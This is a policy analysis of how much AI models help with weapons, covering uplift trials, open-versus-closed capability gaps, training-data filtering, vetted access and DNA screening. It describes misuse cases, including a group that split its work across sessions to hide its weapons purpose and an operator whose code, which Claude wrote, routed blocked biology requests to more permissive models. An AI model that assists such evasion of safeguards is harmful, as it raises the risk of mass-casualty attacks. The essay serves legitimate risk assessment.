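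The sceptics have other reasons besides tacit knowledge. The Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy thinks today's chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but that models designed for biological research could change this, according to enikos.gr's Greek account of *New York Times* reporting. In Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, the Australian security researcher Brendan Walker-Munro says that having a recipe is different from being able to carry it out. The article adds that an attacker would need equipment and materials costing tens of thousands of dollars. That would stop many lone individuals but not a well-funded group. The article also reports experts' concern that automated laboratories will make practical skill less important.

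Repeating Active Site's trial with current models could settle part of this dispute. Many more people should finish the tasks now if the main problem in 2025 was the models' wrong answers, but the results should hardly change if it was a lack of tacit knowledge.

Even a large improvement in beginners' lab success would not raise the risk of an attack by the same proportion, because an attacker also needs the motive, the materials and a way to avoid being caught. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found that models made beginners five times as likely to succeed, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is only a judgement, but doubling the likelihood of an event that could kill millions would matter a great deal.

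### What models do for trained scientists

Researchers have studied beginners partly because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they had the means. That would be about 300 people in the United States, but probably none of the roughly 200,000 people there with a biology doctorate. Under this assumption, a model that gave beginners the means would be far worse than one that helped only experts.

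Past attacks suggest paying more attention to how much AI models help trained people than to how much they help beginners. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in chemistry and biology. The FBI concluded that a senior American biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Trained people can also recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, so they will probably benefit from a new model before beginners do. If a government waits to act until beginners succeed in a trial, experts may have gained dangerous help much earlier.

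The evidence on trained scientists comes mainly from tests that developers run before releasing a model. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. Graders then checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

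The group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the group with only the internet, but their protocols still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Working alone, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0, so the biologists added little on this measure. Anthropic warned that even a perfect protocol would be much easier to write than to carry out, because the procedure is difficult for experts too.

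In a second trial, ten similar biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The graders judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. In several cases, the model developed a user's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. Anthropic does not mention a comparison group that worked without the model, so the results show how good the plans were but not how much the model improved them.

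Anthropic repeated the planning exercise with Claude Mythos 5, this time using five teams, each made up of a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI models. Anthropic reports that the teams found the model moderately or highly useful at most stages, but every plan still had critical gaps.

An exercise with a peaceful aim produced more worrying results. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using models, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three non-specialist teams did better than all the specialists. The teams took 16 hours to do work that the graders estimated would have taken about 72 working days without AI.

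If a model can replace scarce expertise in defending crops, it may be able to do the same for someone designing a weapon. But the exercise had only six teams, and none worked without the model, so the graders could only estimate the time saved. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell their work from the other participants' work. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

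Expert testers of Mythos 5.1 also reported that the model proposed over-optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures turned out to be guesses. People who knew the subject tended to catch such mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. The biology experts typically rated the model 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. None of Anthropic's testers has yet given any model a 4, the rating for help comparable to that of a world-leading expert.

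Anthropic's public statements have nevertheless become stronger. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks. It adds that the model could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The published trials give this claim some support but do not prove it, since they were small, took place on paper and often lacked a comparison group. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful, though the claim gives it a reason to restrict what it sells.

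Because Anthropic already treats several models as having reached its lower threshold, its newer assessments focus on experts, as *Review of the CB risk determination* points out. But no published trial seems to have measured how much a model helps experts in the laboratory. METR expects such trials to be considerably harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, their skills vary widely, and success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new. Researchers would also have to avoid creating the danger they want to measure.

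### Chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons

There is little evidence on chemical weapons. In a trial of Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three had only the internet, which is too small a comparison group to be reliable. According to Anthropic, the model provided significant help, and participants thought that it made up for expertise they lacked. But the plans relied on untested physical assumptions, and the model could not work out how to produce a weapon in quantity. It also made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as real ones.

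Expert testers rated Mythos 5 higher in chemistry than in biology. Two testers thought Mythos 5.1 was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a score of zero. This disagreement suggests that the result depends heavily on what the tester asks and already knows.

MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the aim of a specialised AI system for discovering drugs, and it generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. To turn one of these molecules into a weapon, someone would still have to make the substance, keep it stable and spread it. The article reports that many scientists consider current protections sufficient.

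There seems to be no published trial of whether AI models help people build nuclear weapons. A model might help a government that already has the fissile material and needs engineering work, but no public evidence shows how much.

Some of the clearest evidence that models have contributed to real weapons projects concerns conventional arms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six such cases. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and hid its purpose by dividing the work among many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Freelancers in Russia used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. A researcher in China used it to build software for choosing targets among an opponent's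 air defences, and ran a separate model on an internal network.

These people already had relevant expertise and equipment, and the model did skilled work they would otherwise have had to do themselves or pay for. Rockets and drones aren't normally weapons of mass destruction, although the Yemeni group was also working on a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The cases still show that a real weapons programme may use a model mainly for engineering. Tests of beginners following a recipe don't measure that kind of help.

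### Research with two possible purposes

The same September 2026 publication describes five cases in biology. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. It believes they were working scientists and does not claim that any of them intended harm. Each project had a plausible peaceful purpose.

| Research | Possible benefit | Why Anthropic was concerned |
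|---|---|---|
| Changes that make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Vaccines and treatments | The work was planned for a military institute, and a platform hid where its users were |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Earlier warning of dangerous natural strains | The plan could create a virus with greater pandemic potential |
| How a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system | Weakened viruses | The same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus |
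| A collection of venom molecules and software to improve them | Painkillers and other drugs | Some of the molecules could lead to paralysing agents |
| The redesign of several toxins | New treatments | The researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in official reports |

Claude's contribution varied across the three cases. Its safeguards blocked the original request about the mosquito-borne virus, but Claude later helped edit some of the research papers. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the safeguards limited this work to Anthropic's weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged mainly clerical. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The safeguards allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

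The venom and toxin projects also went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed its biology filter to stop beginners from making known weapons, not to stop scientists from studying new molecules that might become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably determine a user's intentions in such work, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to people they have vetted.

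Knowing a researcher's intentions might not be enough either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed their research was basic or defensive. A scientist could therefore describe a project honestly to Claude and still be contributing to a weapon.

The five cases show that trained scientists with access to laboratories want to use advanced models for sensitive research, and that some will work hard to get around restrictions. They do not show that anyone was building a weapon. They also do not measure how much Claude helped, because nobody knows how the same projects would have gone without it. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian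 science. The company does not regard the cases as evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

Developers of open-weight models have no comparable record, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that such misuse is rare. Refusals by a closed model may also send some users to other models. In the first case, the platform's operator returned within days of Anthropic's ban and changed the service to send sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

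## How much risk one more open release adds

Uplift trials mostly compare people who have a model with people who have none, but anyone who might misuse a new release can already use older models. The risk a new release adds depends on how much more capable it is than those older models, and on how well the owners of closed models can prevent misuse of them.

### The distance between open and closed models

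The further open models lag behind closed ones, the longer governments have to act on a danger first seen in a closed model. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. It estimates that the best open models trailed by about four months in the first part of 2026, though the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) notes that this uses a generous definition of catching up. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a range of four to eight months. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that closed models were less than a year ahead.

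In July 2026, AISI published its own measurement of how far open models trail closed ones at cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need a decade of experience, and had them attack a simulated company network. For each open model, AISI found the closed model with a similar score and counted the months between their release dates. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), matched models in much the same way in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

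| Open model | What the evaluators tested | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

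AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a closed model released seven months earlier. It may also be a poor guide to the future. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI does not claim to know how soon open models will match them.

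Kimi K3 is an example of how uneven the gap can be. The two institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, 2026, a few days before its weights were due. ExploitBench, one of the tests, measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in Chrome's code into a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 achieved the most serious kind of attack in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models averaged 20. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the American models reached step 28.5.

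How much risk K3 added therefore depends on the comparison. It was far behind the best closed models, but it completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. Only four released models had done that in the institutes' earlier tests, and all of them were closed. K3 added nothing to what closed models could already do, but it added a good deal to what a person could do with a downloaded model and no supervision.

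The gap is surprisingly large for a model that ranked third on an index of general ability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected in *Import AI 465* (2026) that Moonshot had tuned K3 to well-known tests and somewhat weakened its other abilities as a result. The Decoder offers another explanation. An American official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, and Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computers, so those answers would have taught K3 little about such attacks. If that is right, the filters on closed models also slow open models from gaining the filtered abilities. But this explanation rests on an allegation, and nobody has tested whether filters have the same effect in biology.

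### What the tests show about biology

The official measurements of the gap cover general ability and cyberattacks, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. K3, one of the most capable open models ever released, went out with an official joint assessment that covers only cyberattacks. That assessment has no results on biological weapons, which dominate the argument about withholding weights.

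K3's results on ExploitBench show that a figure for general ability can't replace this missing data. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models lead open ones by around four months. However, BioTIER tests whether models refuse dangerous questions, not what they can do. The four-month figure is also the same as Epoch AI's for general ability, so it is probably not a separate measurement of biology.

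SecureBio also runs a public dashboard of biology tests, with an index built the same way as Epoch's, which could supply a proper estimate. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.5, a closed frontier model. It scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every human expert who had taken it. If open models trailed by seven months in virology, one would have matched that score by November. Nobody seems to have published whether one did.

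The best-documented case is gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open models. The difference between gpt-oss-120b and o3 on tests of tacit knowledge in biology is very small. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test that also covered troubleshooting, and that other leading open models had similar scores. Wallace and colleagues found that the version they had retrained to be as dangerous as possible scored one point above o3 on their tacit-knowledge test and below it on their other biology tests.

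The comparison with other open models was more relevant to OpenAI's decision. On three of the four main tests, at least one Chinese model was about as good as gpt-oss or only slightly worse. On the fourth, which asked models to work out what had gone wrong in a real laboratory procedure, gpt-oss was clearly better than all of them. In separate tests run with SecureBio, the retrained version of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a DeepSeek model with web access. Because o3 came out in April 2025 and gpt-oss in August, this suggests that open models were about four months behind closed ones in biology, but the estimate is based on a single pair of models from well over a year ago.

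Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much their model differed from other open models, because they retrained only their own and gave it better tools. An attacker could have improved the others too. METR (2025) reviewed the method but did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is more recent but less informative about weapons. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on a test of difficult physics, chemistry and biology problems. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which people could already download, scored 73.5%, a difference well within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview scored 83%. CAISI also asked the models sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer of these questions than the American models' safeguards did, and its answers were more detailed, but it refused more often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

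These answers may not have been correct. CAISI scored whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the detail was accurate, so a confident but useless answer could score highly. The result is also a poor measure of what the release added, because anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines can remove its refusals. SecureBio's finding that the most cautious model refused almost every dangerous question while the best open model refused fewer than half is a poor measure for the same reason. Better refusals in an open model would mainly stop people who don't bother to remove them or get a copy from someone who has.

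### Why equal ability does not mean equal risk

A downloadable model poses more risk than a hosted one with identical test scores, because only the hosted one keeps its monitoring and account bans. Suppose 100 people a year seek serious help with a weapon from the hosted model, and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If another company then publishes an equally capable model, all 100 can get the help, up from 10. If the safeguards had stopped only 20, the number would rise from 80 to 100. The risk added by an equally capable open release therefore grows as closed companies get better at preventing misuse, which is awkward for open developers.

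It is hard to say which case is closer to reality. In mid-2025, most participants in one study had little trouble getting sensitive biology answers from models with safeguards. Anthropic's filters now block more, though scientists with a plausible purpose have still received a great deal of help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that it remains unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

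OpenAI's analysis of gpt-oss was closer to the second case. OpenAI used a version of o3 trained not to refuse as its closed baseline, assuming that a clever attacker might get nearly as much help from the ordinary o3 by tricking it. This baseline is a reasonable estimate of the most an attacker could get from o3, but most attackers would have got less, so gpt-oss added more for them than a comparison of test scores suggests.

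Cost also matters, because an attacker who can afford many more attempts may succeed with a weaker model. AISI estimated that one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that, because developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2, so this stricter standard comes partly from a company that openly releases its most capable models. They expect high computing costs to limit misuse of the largest models mainly to well-resourced groups, but add that one such group could remove a model's safeguards and share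 the result with people who could not have removed them themselves.

Tse and colleagues also hold that a release adds very little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. The two views are compatible if "elsewhere" means an earlier open model. People already have copies of that model on private drives and can use them without supervision, so a second model with the same abilities gives an attacker hardly anything new unless it is much cheaper or easier to run. An equally capable closed model is a much weaker reason to publish.

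### How small additions accumulate

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each looks acceptable by itself. OpenAI's researchers gave a similar warning when they published gpt-oss and advised developers to consider the total risk as well as the risk their own release adds.

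The arithmetic is that of compound interest. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 each year of an attack that would kill a million people, which is 1,000 expected deaths a year. A company publishes a model that raises the risk by a tenth, to 1,100 expected deaths. The next company's model raises the new figure by a tenth, to 1,210. After ten releases:

Total risk = 1,000 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2,594 expected deaths a year

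If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, the risk ends up 2.6 times what it was at the start, though every developer could truthfully say that its model added only 10% to the existing risk. The additions also grow, because each is a tenth of a larger number. From a starting risk of 1,000 expected deaths a year, the first release adds 100 and the tenth adds 236.

Evaluators would probably not notice the risk added by any single release. The laboratory trial of beginners was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the odds, so a trial of that size would have almost no chance of detecting a 10% increase.

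The example assumes that every release adds some risk. But several releases in a row might add none if they only help with tasks that earlier models already handled well, while the attacker still lacks something no model can supply, such as materials. Or one release might provide the last help an attacker needs and add more risk than all the others combined.

It also assumes that society's defences stay the same. If better defences cut the risk by about 9% between one release and the next, they would cancel a 10% rise, and the total risk would not grow. Open models might help improve those defences. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of the research group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can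 change its methods within a week, while a hospital takes longer. Defenders adapt even more slowly in biology.

### If somebody else would publish anyway

A developer at the end of such a series can reply that if a rival is about to publish an equally good model, withholding this one will not keep the ability from anybody for long. This argument has some support, since DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss.

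The tenth release in the example adds 236 expected deaths a year. If a rival is certain to publish an equal model in six months, withholding the release avoids half of that, or 118 expected deaths. After six months, the risk is the same as if the developer had published. Counting all of the model's future risk against its developer would therefore include harm that would have happened anyway. The benefits need the same correction, since users lose the model for only six months.

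The rival's release is rarely certain, though. Suppose there are three chances in four that a rival publishes after six months, and one in four that nobody does so for two years. The average delay is then:

0.75 × 6 months + 0.25 × 24 months = 10.5 months

That is nearly twice as long, because of a possibility the developer thought unlikely. A company has a commercial reason to believe that its rivals are close behind, so outsiders should check that claim against test results in the dangerous field itself. In July 2026, a company that wanted to publish a model with the best available hacking skills could not have said that K3 was about to offer the same skills.

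Publishing may also speed up the development of the next dangerous model. Rivals can study the weights, build on them, and train their own models on unlimited answers from a copy that never refuses. If this speeds up their work, the release brings later models forward as well as moving one model forward by six months.

The value of these months depends on how people use them. AISI describes the gap in cyber ability as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Z.AI used a delay this way with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, it first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In biology, six months is a short time and would not have been enough even to run the laboratory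 trial of beginners.

The argument has a further problem when several companies use it. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each publishes because it expects the other four to do so. Each may be right that holding back alone would achieve almost nothing, yet if all five held back, the public would be safer for as long as they did. The argument excuses a single company from a nearly useless sacrifice, but it gives governments no reason to let all five publish and, if anything, supports a rule that applies to everyone.

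### Which baseline to use

Defenders of open release usually want to compare a new model with everything available on the day of release. This comparison shows what difference the developer's decision will make, but not how much the risk has grown over a series of releases.

Those who favour capability thresholds tend to prefer a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021 in OpenAI's framework. With a fixed baseline, the tenth developer in the example would have to report a risk 2.6 times the original. It also prevents one careless release from lowering the standard for every company that follows.

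Capping the total risk from open models does not settle how to treat the next release. Suppose a government lets open models at most double the original risk. Seven releases bring it to 1.95 times the original, so they are all allowed, and the eighth would bring it to 2.14. The government must now stop the eighth developer, whose model raises the risk by about the same percentage as each of the others did. Blocking it prevents only that last increase, since the first seven models stay in circulation. And if companies can tell that the limit is near, each has a reason to publish early, before the others use up the allowance.

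A fixed baseline also becomes harder to use over time. To measure uplift against the tools of 2021, researchers need a comparison group working without modern AI, but a real attacker in 2026 would have it. Even if the measurement is correct, a regulator may learn little from it about the effect of one more release.

The two baselines are more useful together. The fixed baseline shows how much the danger has grown and whether governments should strengthen defences or tighten the rules for every developer, while the current baseline shows how much difference publishing or withholding a particular model would make. Tse and colleagues propose something close to this. They would judge each release against existing models but regularly review whether the accumulated trend calls for a different threshold. The review would have to come early, because once the total risk is too high, no developer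 can reduce it by withholding its next model.

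## Whether narrower measures could do the job

Withholding a model's weights denies them to everyone, including the great majority who would never misuse them. That is hard to justify if a milder measure would prevent the same harm. An American court would probably also ask about alternatives, since a law may not burden speech more than necessary. Licences that forbid weapons work are the mildest measure, but they restrain only people who obey them. Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, or give the weights only to people they have checked. Governments can leave the model alone and control the DNA and other materials an attacker would need.

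### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

Training a model to refuse requests leaves dangerous knowledge in its weights, whereas filtering its training data aims to keep it from learning that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and others on the same text after filtering.

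The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen", and passed about 92% of documents. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then read the other 8% and rejected those that looked hazardous. This took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged.

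The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions about hazardous biology and about as well on general knowledge. They also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining (each a small adjustment to the weights) on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining a model for a harmless purpose can also accidentally remove some of those earlier safeguards, but it did not undo the effects of filtering.

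O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many for someone who already has the equipment and skill to run 100. They expect the shortage of good training material to be the bigger obstacle. The relatively harmless documents and test questions they used had cost another team more than $200,000 to assemble, and dangerous ones should be harder to get. This difficulty would stop many individuals, but a state weapons programme has its own experts and documents.

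Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone supplies in a document. Additional training that disrupts how the model processes such material reduced this problem, but no combination of defences held up against retraining and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the document with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. But beginners in the computer-based trial did about four times as well with models as with the internet alone, so a model's explanations can help a lot even when the facts are public.

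Filtering a model's training data does not reduce software freedom. Anyone may still run, study, change and share the model, and Stallman says that developers need not build in abilities they disapprove of. Filtering does disadvantage people with a good use for the missing knowledge, such as vaccine researchers. How much is unclear, because O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of harmless knowledge, since they judged that these subjects overlap too much with the hazardous ones.

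The larger uncertainty is whether the results apply to the models people worry about. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models tested. Those models were tested on multiple-choice questions and could not compete with other open models of their size. A much more capable model might work out from related science what a small one could know only by memorising it.

### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

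In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced that it had used filtering to limit the cyberattack abilities, though not the biology knowledge, of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the frontier. The Indian Express reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and error, but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The company planned to publish the filtered model's weights by November 4, and Metro Libre later reported their release.

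The filtered model fell 19 points short of a perfect score, twice the 9.5-point shortfall without filtering. But it still did better than its predecessor, K3, which anyone could already download. Filtering therefore reduced the danger of the release, but the release still added to what an attacker could do with an open model.

One likely reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that can find a mistake to fix it can usually find the same mistake to exploit it. Biology may be easier to separate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as going along with harmful requests.

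Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a marginal-risk standard with a generous baseline, because it would allow an open model to match the best closed models in cyber capability, even though the owners of closed models can monitor and ban users.

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their training data, but none had explained exactly what it removed or how well the removal worked. Since then, no developer of a leading open-weight model seems to have published a comparison for biology like Moonshot's, with scores for the same model with and without the material. If such a comparison showed that the filtered version did far worse at solving problems in virus research and no worse at ordinary medicine, the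 case for withholding its weights would be much weaker.

### Models that design biology

Evo 2 is a prominent open-weight example of the specialised tools biologists use to predict what a change to a gene will do or to design new molecules. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data so that the model would be of little use for making such viruses more dangerous. Most users lose little from this, since scientists who study crops or human genes do not need a model trained on human viruses, though a scientist developing a vaccine might.

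Wei, Siegel and Henderson cite later research that found people with access to the weights can partly undo such omissions. They also say that Evo 2's abilities in this area are still too modest and unreliable to be easily turned into a weapon. For example, its predictions of the effects of mutations had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real results, where 1 would be perfect. The omission may therefore have been good enough for Evo 2, mainly because the model is weak at the dangerous tasks anyway, but it would be a poor reason to publish a much stronger successor.

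Most developers of such tools have not done even this much. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cites the report's finding that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Many of these tools come from university groups, which have less money for safety testing than a large AI company and may never have considered a staged release.

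### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A developer who filters the training data has to give everyone the same limited model, or pay to train another one for users with a legitimate need for the missing knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both the limited model and the fuller one from a single round of training. The work comes from Anthropic and AE Studio, a software and research company.

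The method adds small modules to the model, one for each sensitive subject. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module, but updates the main part of the model only some of the time. Training on ordinary text always updates the main part, sometimes with a module switched on, so that the main part works well with or without one. Most of the model's knowledge of virology should then end up in the virology module, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights.

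Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and modest retraining did not easily restore the knowledge. Five versions of the model with different abilities cost one-fifth as much to train as five separately filtered models.

The modular method did better than filtering when half the labels were missing, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet correctly. In that test, filtered models performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. For models trained with modules, the figure was 60%. Roland and colleagues think that once a module begins to specialise, it also absorbs much of the related unlabelled material.

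Filtering also worked better as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, which is some evidence against the worry that larger models will work out what is missing. But K3 is more than 500 times larger than the biggest model in the study, and the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone carry out a project. The study leaves open whether the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant would mix the knowledge back in. It may be impossible to separate dangerous knowledge cleanly from useful knowledge where the two overlap heavily.

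Anthropic's Dario Amodei mentioned this research in his July post as a promising way to make open weights safer, but a developer has to adopt it before training begins. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a similar method for existing models, in which developers add new components, concentrate the hazardous knowledge in them, and remove them before release. The separation is incomplete, so the method still needs a final round of training to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model.

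With either method, the public would get a model that respects the four freedoms, while the developer could keep the complete version and sell vetted customers hosted access to it. Stallman would accept the public model but object to the hosted one. Outsiders would have to trust that the developer had removed what it claimed to remove. The best check would be a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, in which skilled people try to restore the dangerous abilities before the developer releases the weights.

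### Staged release and vetted researchers

Removing knowledge makes the model less useful to everyone. Vetted access keeps the model whole but limits who can use it. The arrangements differ a good deal in how much freedom they leave:

| Arrangement | Run it for any purpose | Study and change it | Pass on copies, changed or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model with open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
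| Weights for vetted laboratories under contract | Only for approved work | Yes, within the laboratory | No |
| Research in a closed test environment | Only for approved work | Partly | No |
| Hosted service for vetted customers | Within the provider's rules | Very little | No |
| Staged release, once the weights are public | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Vetted laboratories that receive the weights can still study and change the model, which is the freedom most important to science. They lose the right to share it and have to explain what they want it for, which the Free Software Foundation says no user should have to do. This is a serious loss for the free-software movement, but biologists are used to such restrictions because they already need permission to work with dangerous pathogens.

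O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper form of vetted access that relies on the main weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use information supplied to it. A company could host a filtered model for everyone and let only trusted users connect it to a library of sensitive papers. A vaccine researcher would then get most of the benefit of an unfiltered model, and the company could withdraw access to the library if somebody misused it. This works only if the model stays on the company's servers, since someone who downloaded it could connect it to any documents they had.

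Vetting is better at keeping out strangers than at catching insiders. The biodefence scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would probably have passed any credential check, and so would most of the scientists at Biopreparat. Strict checks can also exclude honest people, such as a capable biologist at a little-known university in a poor country.

Staged release withholds software freedoms only temporarily, and Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 shows that a company can delay publishing a model's weights and still release them later. The delay helps defenders more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, but in both cases it gives testers a chance to find dangers before the weights are published, which can't be undone. Delay doesn't make a dangerous model safe, so if testing shows that a model is too dangerous to release, the developer has to keep it closed and offer it only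 as a hosted service.

### Screening orders for DNA

A person with a design for a virus still has to make the virus, and many ways of doing so involve buying synthetic DNA. Suppliers can therefore screen orders. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a supplier compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order.

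Screening offers the same protection whether the attacker used an open model, a stolen one, a foreign one or a library book. It also places no restrictions on software, so developers could publish any weights and users could do anything with them. The inconvenience would fall on people who buy DNA. Both defenders of open release and closed developers have good reason to support screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

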